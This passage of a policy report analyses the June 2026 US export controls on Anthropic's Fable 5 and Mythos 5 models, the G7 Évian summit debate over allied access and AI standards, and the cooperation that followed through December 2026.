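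The White House was friendly in public but made no specific commitment on access. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a White House official said in a statement that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

The British government had asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies. An anonymous US official told the *New York Post* that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. But officials also indicated that if they relaxed the restrictions, they would more likely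 do so for the whole world, which is what happened with Fable 5.

### The trusted partners scheme

While officials in Washington were ruling out exemptions from the ban on foreign users, diplomats in Évian were discussing one that would give a limited number of trusted partners access to American frontier models. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner on 15 June. The details came from anonymous diplomats, and the White House statement did not mention the scheme.

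One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. If France qualified as a country, French hospitals and banks might all get access, with the French government answering for them. If only companies could qualify, the US government would choose which French banks got access.

Partners would use the models for cyber defence, to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before rivals such as China could exploit them. This is narrower than von der Leyen's request at the lunch that citizens as well as companies be able to use the best models.

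Nobody said publicly who would choose the partners. Presumably the Commerce Department would have, because only it could waive its licence requirement.

The least clear part of the scheme is what partners would owe in return. Diplomatic sources quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) presented it as a way to "exchange innovations" while keeping China from catching up, which implies that partners would have to guard what they received. Lehane's remarks suggest that they might also have to accept American-led standards. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), published in August by the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, raised the more demanding possibility that Washington could offer restricted technology only to countries that bought American technology from chips to applications. That was speculation about future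 bargaining, and no report from Évian mentions such a demand. It would have been very awkward for von der Leyen, who had just proposed laws to make Europe less dependent on American suppliers.

Diplomats told The National that the talks were "delicate and evolving". Leaders were still discussing the scheme on the summit's last day, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), and left without publishing any terms.

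### The letter of 26 June

Nine days after the lunch, Lutnick did let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. All of them were American.

Lutnick's first letter had gone to Amodei. His second went to Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. They report that Amodei stayed out of the talks to reduce friction, while Tom Brown, another co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He had considered "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and decided that the safeguards were appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols,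 standards and releases, but did not explain what that involved.

More than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies, regained access, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic described them as organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*, pointed out that the administration had not publicly explained how it chose them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) found it unsurprising that all of them were from the United States. No European organisation was on the list, even though the EU had signed up to Pax Silica that same week.

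The letter helped some Europeans because, according to Mayer Brown, it covered the foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic itself. An Italian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick had replaced a test of each user's nationality with a test of the employer's, which was more workable and no longer locked Anthropic's own researchers out of their model. But the change did nothing for European institutions, so an Italian power company still could not use it.

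It is also odd that Mythos 5 came back first, since it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Lutnick's second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, probably because anyone with an account could use it, while Mythos 5 had a short list of known users. But if knowing the users makes a model safe to share, a vetted European bank should have qualified too, as should ENISA, which had been due to join Anthropic's programme. Officials may have started with the organisations they could check fastest. Without published criteria, Europeans could not tell whether officials had assessed and rejected them or had not assessed them at all.

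The government's actions also affected OpenAI, which limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day at the administration's request. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the first users, while OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. In either case, European customers now had to wait for the US government before they could use the newest models from two leading American developers.

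### How foreign users regained access

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic gives that date in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and US senators give the same chronology in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July.

| Date | US decision | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
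|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign user | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exemption for certain trusted partners | Still off | Back for more than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | End of export controls on both models | Back worldwide from 1 July | Foreign partners still waiting |

The conditions applied to Anthropic. Its announcement mentions none for foreign governments and no nationality check for users. The company trained a new classifier that blocks, in more than 99% of cases, the jailbreak Amazon had found. Researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The drawback for users, in Europe as in the US, was that Fable 5 would more often mistake ordinary programming for hacking and pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

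Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help test them. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Von der Leyen wanted evaluators on both sides of the Atlantic to share much the same things. Anthropic hoped that the arrangement might become a template for "global coordination", but it named only American agencies in its commitments and mentioned no European evaluator in its account of the repair.

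Ending the export controls changed less for Mythos 5 than it seemed to. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve foreign organisations, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to bring back its international partners. The administration therefore kept a say over foreign access without a formal rule. A European bank had even less of a formal process to rely on than before, since a company can apply for a licence and challenge a refusal. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commission was still hoping on 1 July to "intensify" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again.

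Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concluded that Anthropic had in effect restored the situation from before the order. That is about right for someone using Fable 5 to write software, but it overstates the recovery for the foreign organisations that had lost Mythos. Every foreign customer also now knew that a cutoff could happen.

There is little sign that von der Leyen's argument about mutual interest changed what US officials decided, though the Évian summit may have made them keener to finish quickly. Macron said on 17 June that the talks had produced "real openings" and that he was confident about the coming weeks, and Fable 5 was back within a fortnight. But US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, and the settlement followed that course. If allied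 pressure had been decisive, the list of 26 June would probably have included at least a few European names.

### Selling American AI while restricting the best of it

The June order conflicted with the administration's own trade policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to spread American AI around the world so that other countries would not turn to Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department, which stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners, also runs the main program for doing this, the American AI Exports Program.

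Under the programme, groups of companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models, cybersecurity and applications that a foreign government or business can buy whole. The department invited proposals from April to June 2026 and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The commerce secretary decides which packages to support. Those chosen may get help from American diplomats, access to federal financing and faster export licences.

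GPPi reports that officials said they had received more applications than expected, but former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more. It is hard to conclude much from the number alone, because many of the companies that applied already sell abroad without government help. GPPi wondered whether they needed the programme at all.

The rules favour American products. At least 51% of the hardware by value should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. Chinese companies cannot take part. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can be the main supplier of models or hardware, but only in its home country. Mistral could supply the model for a package sold in France, running on American chips, but could not be the main supplier for one sold in Poland, which makes the exception unattractive to a company that wants to serve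 all of Europe.

The exports programme differs from von der Leyen's proposal to "invest together". She had said at the lunch that the EU was "becoming a leading market for the adoption of industrial AI", and the programme treats Europe as a market, though European companies such as Siemens or Ericsson could supply American-led groups. GPPi cautioned Europeans against assuming that the programme was mainly about them, since its most likely targets are large countries where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

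Washington can both promote and control AI exports if it sells most of its AI freely and withholds only the few most dangerous models. GPPi argued that the United States would gain from this combination, and that any administration with such a lead in AI would be tempted to use access as "a carrot and stick". But the combination works only if customers can tell in advance which products they might lose, and Fable 5 was on general sale for just three days before it became unavailable.

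By September Lutnick was promoting Anthropic, which he had restricted in June. Less than twelve weeks after the June order, he gave Tom Brown the floor at a meeting of G20 ministers on innovation to introduce the company. He had said the day before that Anthropic was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

The administration was less accommodating about European rules. As the summit began, Trump was threatening a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American companies. Macron was still looking for a compromise when the summit ended, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). Reports of the talks with Lutnick do not mention a demand to change the AI Act in exchange for access. Still, von der Leyen was proposing joint safety work, with the EU's part based on binding law,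 to a government that was fighting European regulation of American technology in several areas. That may be one reason nobody in Washington publicly took up the offer.

### The security case

The administration defended the order as a way to keep American technology from users such as Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). "We can't have frontier models running amok," a senior White House official told the *New York Post*.

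The refusal to exempt allies makes some sense on this view. If a jailbreak turns Fable 5 into a hacking tool for anyone with an account, a Russian intelligence officer could get access through a front company in London or Milan. An exemption for Britain would then open the route that the order was meant to close. The official who called an exemption illogical did not state this argument, but it is probably the best one for that position.

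Lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that basis. A rule based on nationality also does not catch a front company that opens an account in Delaware under an American citizen's name.

Anthropic's later tests weakened the case further. Every model it tried could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those results are right, the jailbreak would have given Chinese intelligence nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic wasn't neutral, but the government's behaviour fits its account, since officials lifted the controls once the company had retrained a classifier and promised closer cooperation.

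The general worry about jailbreaks still holds, since Anthropic itself expects people to find more. That would justify closer testing and a quick way to stop a dangerous model, but it is a much weaker reason to shut out a British bank while readmitting an American one.

In an interview after the summit, Trump was asked about using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private companies, to control the AI industry. He said he would be willing to use the act but was not sure he had to, because the industry had so far been "very responsible", according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat*. He also said that a competitor and part owner had "turned Anthropic in" and that he thought the Anthropic affair had worked out very well.

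### The cost in trust

Kerry, the former acting commerce secretary, argued that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy". He thought a country that wants the world to run on American AI cannot also treat its allies as adversaries without warning. He counted 46 countries publicly funding some 135 projects to build their own AI, and expected the cutoff to encourage more. Most of those projects must have begun before June, so the count reflects existing distrust that the order could deepen, rather than the effect of the order itself.

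He cites the aftermath of the Snowden revelations as evidence of lasting harm. The Obama administration declassified documents, added safeguards for foreigners and opened talks with other governments, and American companies began publishing how many data requests they received. Even so, the EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a third is under challenge.

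Other critics focused on the process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but saw in them "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. The senators objected that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had settled the matter "outside of public view". Without a published account of what went wrong and what counted as a fix, foreign customers can't estimate the chance of another cutoff.

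The administration replied in general terms. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said in late June that its work had kept America the leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". Trump blamed the Europeans, telling Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that they were "losing their way entrepreneurially". On that view, Europe is exposed to American decisions because it failed to build competitive companies. Von der Leyen would agree with some of that, but it does not address Kerry's point that customers who fear a cutoff will look for other suppliers.

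European customers may not actually leave. After 2013, Europeans talked a lot about escaping American technology, yet European cloud providers later lost market share at home. The distrust lasted, but people kept buying the better product. Kerry's warning may prove more accurate for AI, because the June order cut off the service, which surveillance never did. The most likely damage to American companies is therefore that cautious customers will keep a second supplier ready and hold back their most essential work, while still paying for the best American model for everything else.

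## How did other leaders and the AI companies respond?

Most of the leaders who spoke about AI at Évian wanted to work with Washington, but in a wider group of democracies than the US-Europe partnership von der Leyen described. The heads of the leading American AI companies wanted common standards, with the United States in charge of them. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI objected that US control of the standards would give American companies a lasting hold on other countries' markets. The leaders adopted no joint declaration on frontier models, only a paragraph in a statement about economic growth.

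### Macron's platform of democracies

Emmanuel Macron had the most developed position of the national leaders, and he had mixed views of the June order. He called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He also wanted to keep such models away from authoritarian regimes, but he seems to have objected to Washington shutting out democracies as well.

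Like von der Leyen, Macron appealed to American self-interest, but he focused on sales rather than banks. According to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), he said nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. This warning is credible only if customers have alternatives, so Macron backed it by promising more money for France's own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that he had also discussed options directly with Amodei and planned separate meetings with executives from Meta and OpenAI.

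After the lunch, Macron announced what he called a platform for cooperation. According to the transcript of his *G7* press conference (2026), "a number of democracies" would use it to set common standards for AI and share what they learn about its effects on security. He wanted the countries' security agencies to start working together first. Ministers were to finish the plan in September. He did not say which democracies would take part, but he mentioned an existing base, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada backed and the OECD hosts.

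The platform overlaps with von der Leyen's proposal, since under both, evaluators and agencies would share what they know. One clear advantage of a larger group is that it could include Britain and its well-funded AI Security Institute. But the EU would be one participant among many, alongside France, Germany and Italy with their own seats, and the Trump administration disliked this kind of multilateral arrangement.

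### The other national leaders

Friedrich Merz's position was closest to von der Leyen's. He said Europe needed to engage with Washington so that the benefits of AI remain accessible to all countries, DPA reported. Even before the lunch, he credited the summit with closer cooperation on critical raw materials and AI, according to osna.fm's *Merz Hails G7 Summit Success*. The German Chancellery's *G7 shows of unity and capacity to deliver* claimed "significant progress" on both. The claim about raw materials can easily be checked against Macron's count of 195 joint projects worth €64 billion, but nobody produced a similar list for AI.

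Mark Carney drew the opposite lesson from the cutoff, at least at first. On 14 June he said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they didn't "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He had talked to Macron about AI for 45 minutes on the night of the June order. Earlier in June, before the order, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies, according to the Associated Press.

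Carney also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Before 2008, many banks relied on similar mathematical models of the mortgage market, so they made the same mistake at the same time. If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on one AI model, one letter from Washington can stop work in all of them.

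Yet Carney agreed at the lunch that the United States could lead an international coalition on AI, according to two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC. Carney's office did not respond. If the report is right, his two positions are still compatible, because a country can accept American leadership of a coalition and buy its software elsewhere.

*G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that, according to Lehane of OpenAI, Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board at the lunch. This suggests the kind of body Carney had in mind. The board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018, is based in Basel, works by consensus and issues recommendations that national authorities put into practice themselves. A similar forum for AI would give Washington much less control than Lehane's version, in which helping to write standards is a route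 to continued access. The comparison is also awkward for a club of democracies, because China is a member of the board.

Sanae Takaichi presented Japan as having already led this work through the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, she called for a "trustworthy" framework, stressed the cybersecurity of banks, telephone networks and power supplies, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit. The ministry's summary mentions neither the June order nor a special role for the United States or Europe. She spoke of working with like-minded countries and with the Global South, so her idea of cooperation was broader than von der Leyen's and probably Macron's.

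Keir Starmer's position is less clear. According to *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026), his government reportedly lobbied the White House for the exemption that US officials refused, but it denied that Starmer had sought one. Both could be true if officials made the request and he did not. A special deal for Britain would not have helped a partnership between the US and the EU, and the allies would have lost the support of the country with the most experience of testing American models.

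### What the chief executives asked for

According to Stargardter, Sam Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He proposed an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give countries a place to cooperate.

The passages of his speech that OpenAI and the press published do not mention who would lead the forum, but Lehane told reporters afterwards that the United States would. That changes the offer considerably, because nearly all the models under analysis would be American, and other countries would want some assurance that an American-led body would assess them impartially.

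Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis called for a coalition led by the United States, according to anonymous accounts in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Hassabis also said openly that he wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies, as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

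Amodei reportedly wanted countries to cooperate on much more than standards, including "structured access" to frontier models, a trade in chips and components that excludes China, and issues raised by the use of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. Structured access presumably means giving different users different levels of access, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That would fit the trusted partners scheme.

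Amodei wanted American leadership even though the American government had shut down his best products five days earlier. He was still negotiating with that government and had nothing to lose by praising its leadership. Anthropic had also complained mainly about how Washington acted, which was by letter on a Friday evening, and a coalition with published standards would be more predictable.

All these proposals gave Europe a smaller role than von der Leyen wanted. She had written of a "common responsibility to lead", but in a US-led coalition Europe would follow, with some influence over the rules.

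The smaller companies were less united. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia thought standards would probably have the "highest impact" and were "the most realistic to agree on", Politico reported. Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the Associated Press that people at the lunch agreed "we need something". He accepted that the Americans were ahead, but he saw China in second place and wanted a democracy there instead. Cohere, which had bought the German company Aleph Alpha, would like to take that place and was offering G7 countries partnerships in which customers own their models and data and run them on local computers. Uljan Sharka of Domyn told Politico he did not blame Trump for the order, according to The National.

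### Who would own the standards?

Arthur Mensch was the main dissenter. He told POLITICO that the way to become "unassailable" in other countries was "owning the standards and enforcing them". He described the American offer as "Trust us—we'll set standards here, and then we'll export them to you."

If an American-led body required banks to use only AI models it had certified, and certification took thousands of hours of attacks by approved testers, OpenAI and Google could spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users. Mistral would have to recover it from far fewer. American laboratories would also pass sooner if the tests were based on methods they had used for years. A bank in Madrid that needed a certified model in the meantime would buy an American one, and it might not want to switch once Mistral had its certificate.

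Europe has gained from the same effect. European governments and phone companies settled on the GSM standard for mobile phones in the late 1980s, and Nokia and Ericsson sold GSM equipment worldwide. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also gives Mensch some support, since it aims to ensure that allies are "building on American technology", as Bertuzzi quotes it.

The three leading AI executives published their own proposals in the weeks around and after the summit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them in mid-July and found that all three executives wanted independent testing before release, with the United States setting the terms.

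| Executive | Existing body he took as a model | What the new body would do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | FAA, the US aviation authority | Block a model's release from its first day, as a federal agency |
| Hassabis | FINRA, which the US brokerage industry funds to police itself | Begin with voluntary reviews under federal oversight, which could later become a condition for selling a model |
| Altman | IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate | Certify countries, companies and standards under US leadership, using access to models and markets as leverage |

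Altman's plan is the closest to what Mensch feared, because a country that rejected the standards could lose access to the models. Axios reported that critics saw a similar danger inside the United States, where start-ups would struggle with a certification process that the big companies could easily afford.

Mensch has a stake in this debate. His company sells itself as the alternative to American AI, and in 2023 he argued that the EU's AI Act should regulate products rather than the models underneath them. There are also good replies to his argument. The American proposals cover only the few most powerful models, which don't include Mistral's, so the company might avoid the tests until it caught up. An American certificate also would not exempt anyone from the AI Act unless Brussels agreed. And separate national rules burden small companies too. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation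 to splinter", and a start-up with ten lawyers would gain more than Google from a single set of tests.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the companies' offer "obviously self-serving" but advised the G7 to accept it with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable. Brookings also wanted the standards to cover competition, for example by giving other developers access to computing power. It warned that standards limited to technical matters would let governments look busy while the companies got what they wanted.

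Brookings offers two precedents, which have different implications for Mensch's objection. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards can be blacklisted, which deters foreign banks, so a small group of governments in effect makes rules for everyone else. The Basel Committee, which central bankers founded in 1974 (Brookings dates it to after 2008), writes bank rules that each country's regulator enforces.

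Mensch's objection would be much weaker under a Basel arrangement, because the AI Office would decide what a bad result means in Europe, even though American experts might write much of the test. He would be right if Washington ran a blacklist. His objection is therefore about who issues the certificates and can withdraw them, and the executives mostly answered that the United States should. Von der Leyen's request for cooperation between independent evaluators is much closer to the Basel arrangement.

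### Rivalry with China

China was a subject on which the people at the lunch, who included Trump and Amodei, could more easily agree. POLITICO reported that the leaders and executives united against China as a common enemy, partly because it has the energy supplies that the most powerful models need. Riparbelli said afterwards that the G7 countries and their allies had to "band together" and keep autocratic countries from winning.

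Some of the anxiety comes from the concentration of computing power. The United States and China together control 90% of the world's total, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in Fortune (2026). The other G7 countries therefore have little prospect of matching China without American help.

The US and its allies agreed that China was the rival, but that rivalry can justify either sharing frontier models or withholding them. Sharing them would let allied banks and power companies repair their systems before Chinese hackers got in, and would give American AI to customers who might otherwise buy Chinese AI. But every additional user is another possible source of leaks. The US government had used the argument for withholding on 12 June, and its allies used the argument for sharing on 17 June.

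Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Fortune that Macron was also trying "to play China off of the U.S." to gain leverage over Washington. On 11 June, the day before the cutoff, France had brought the G7, its partner countries and China together for a videoconference on economic imbalances, although Macron wanted to exclude China from discussions of AI standards.

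Excluding China creates a practical problem because some of the best Chinese models are free to download, so a hospital or a criminal in Europe can run them whatever the democracies decide about testing. Bitter also raised the political objection that a framework without China can hardly represent the world. Other forums were competing for that role. In the same six weeks or so, all 193 UN members met in Geneva for a first dialogue on governing AI, and China prepared a conference in Shanghai while promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

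### What the leaders adopted

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements at Évian, on subjects from Ebola to drug trafficking, and none was about AI alone. Frontier models have one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June. In it the leaders made three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, and consider its effects on productivity and jobs.
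- The G7's cyber expert group should, "as appropriate", share more information and identify best practices.
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more to the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

The paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't mention testing before release or access to American models. It does fit one of von der Leyen's arguments, that European and American banks depend on each other. The cyber expert group, which includes EU authorities, has worked on threats to the financial system since 2015. European officials could use the group to ask the US Treasury what Mythos-class models mean for banks, but they would still need permission to use such a model.

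In another part of the statement, about energy and other commodities, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". This came five days after the June order and could be mistaken for a rebuke of it.

Reports also seem to conflict over whether the leaders agreed on AI standards. DPA reported that they did not agree on a joint declaration about access to advanced AI. Bitter wrote that they unanimously agreed to "common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems". That quotation comes from the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors. Bitter omits the end of the sentence, which gives the purpose of the standards as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety".

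A common method for checking whether a chatbot harms a 13-year-old is worth having, but it would do little to show whether a model can break into a power station and has no bearing on who may use Mythos 5. The commitment on children is also mildly worded. The leaders wrote that research "benefits from" common standards and promised to support it, with ministers to review progress by the end of 2026.

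Macron told reporters that a platform for common standards on frontier models was "exactly what we have agreed upon". He was describing a spoken understanding, and none of the texts the leaders adopted commits the United States or anyone else to such a platform.

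## What cooperation had followed by December 2026?

By early December 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and the EU had joined Pax Silica, but both were already under discussion when von der Leyen spoke at Évian. Model testing was the most detailed part of her proposal. European and American officials attended some of the same meetings on it but signed nothing together. None of the steps in the table is legally binding.

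| Step | Date in 2026 | United States | EU | Result | Under way before 17 June? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Late June | Leads the group | Signed | Political declaration | Yes |
| EU-US digital dialogue | 1 July | In talks on its scope | In talks on its scope | No launch announced | Yes, since April |
| ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | 10 September | No published role | ENISA tests the model | Permission from Anthropic | Yes, since about April |
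| "Technology stability board" | 22 September | No reported support | No reported support | Canadian idea | Carney raised a similar idea at the lunch |
| G7 digital ministers' meeting | 20 October | Attended | Attended | Chair's statement, unsigned | Partly |
| Paris Call | 9 November | Attended, did not sign | Not among the signatories | Voluntary commitments | No |

### The G7 after Évian

Macron had said ministers would finish the plan for his platform of democracies in September. No finished plan seems to have appeared that month. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to his G7 counterparts about a separate Canadian idea, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had said the week before that a body modelled on the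 Financial Stability Board would make sense.

Solomon's idea was close to what von der Leyen wanted because it concerned unreleased models. It went further than Carney's comparison to the Financial Stability Board suggests, because that board does not inspect banks itself. A board that evaluated models would need skilled testers and access to unreleased systems, nearly all of which are American. BNN Bloomberg mentions no budget, starting date or American support.

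The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. Both the United States and the EU took part, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026). France, which chaired the meeting, then issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. Participants do not sign a chair's statement, which is the host's account of the discussion.

The same ministers had adopted a joint declaration in Paris on 29 May, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The weaker form in October may reflect American reluctance to sign multilateral texts on AI. It may also mean very little, since a declaration is hard to negotiate in a short online meeting.

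The October statement describes dangers from the models themselves, such as cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and from people who misuse them for hacking or for developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. France also recorded that G7 members needed to coordinate how they identify risks and share information about incidents.

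That is close to what von der Leyen had asked of the G7 on 15 June. But developers would cooperate voluntarily, and the ministers preferred to use existing bodies, including the OECD, standards organisations and the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

CAISI and the AI Office already belonged to that network. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Such exercises help evaluators agree on how to run a test, but von der Leyen wanted them to share their findings on unreleased models.

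The most interesting idea in the statement is a dedicated high-level group. The G7 currently deals with the subject in four places: a digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, the financial cyber experts and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. If a new model could break into payment systems, all four might discuss it separately. A high-level group could bring them together quickly. If one had existed on 12 June, Europeans could have used it to ask Washington what was happening. According to Akinai, the ministers considered creating the group but did not decide to do so.

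It is hard to credit von der Leyen with much of this. The October meeting followed up on the summit and on the ministers' meeting of 29 May, which already had secure AI on its agenda. In their declaration that day, the G7 ministers committed to a "comprehensive and responsible approach" to digital technologies (G7, 2026). The number of organisations reporting voluntarily under the Hiroshima code also grew, from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026, but that continued work Japan had started in 2023.

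### The Paris Call

Macron presented the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November, after bringing together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. AI firms signed it, but the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Six governments signed the Paris declaration on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them and says others could still join. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the EU, and only three of its 27 member states had signed. Of the G7 countries, Germany, Italy and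 the United States were missing.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, but Google and Meta did not. Sakana AI is on the Canadian list of ten companies but not on the Dutch list of nine, with no explanation.

The EU's absence is more surprising than the US's, because much of the text matches what von der Leyen had been asking for. The Commission might have needed the Council's approval to sign, but it joined Pax Silica in June, so procedure alone does not explain the absence well. The signatories were heads of state and government and chief executives, which may also have left no obvious place for the EU.

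Under the declaration, governments, researchers and developers are to work out a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public collection of material such as testing tools. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate". They also promise to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns, and all the signatories promise to share information about serious incidents.

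The Paris Call promises "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. That would mean the AI Act in the EU and mostly voluntary tests in the United States. A company that ignored the call would therefore face no new penalty. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk.

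The declaration also leaves out the two points that mattered most to von der Leyen in June. It does not require independent evaluation before a model's release or give European banks the right to use restricted models.

The Paris Call grew partly out of the Évian summit. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts it builds on. But it came most directly from Macron's platform, not from von der Leyen's appeal to Washington. Macron had described that platform as a group of democracies. Bahrain's king appoints its government, so the country's inclusion in the Paris Call suggests that Macron came to care more about how many countries took part.

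Britain and Canada made a more practical arrangement. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they renewed a partnership between their AI safety institutes on 13 October, with plans to share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The promise to explore evaluations is modest, and neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. Still, the AI Office and CAISI could have announced a similar arrangement after Évian, and they had a dialogue from 2024 to revive.

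### ENISA gets Mythos 5

Europe made more tangible progress on access. Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) reported that the Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5. The agency was already testing the model, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

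The talks had taken five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so they began around April, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos. Anthropic promised ENISA access in early June, but the June order intervened.

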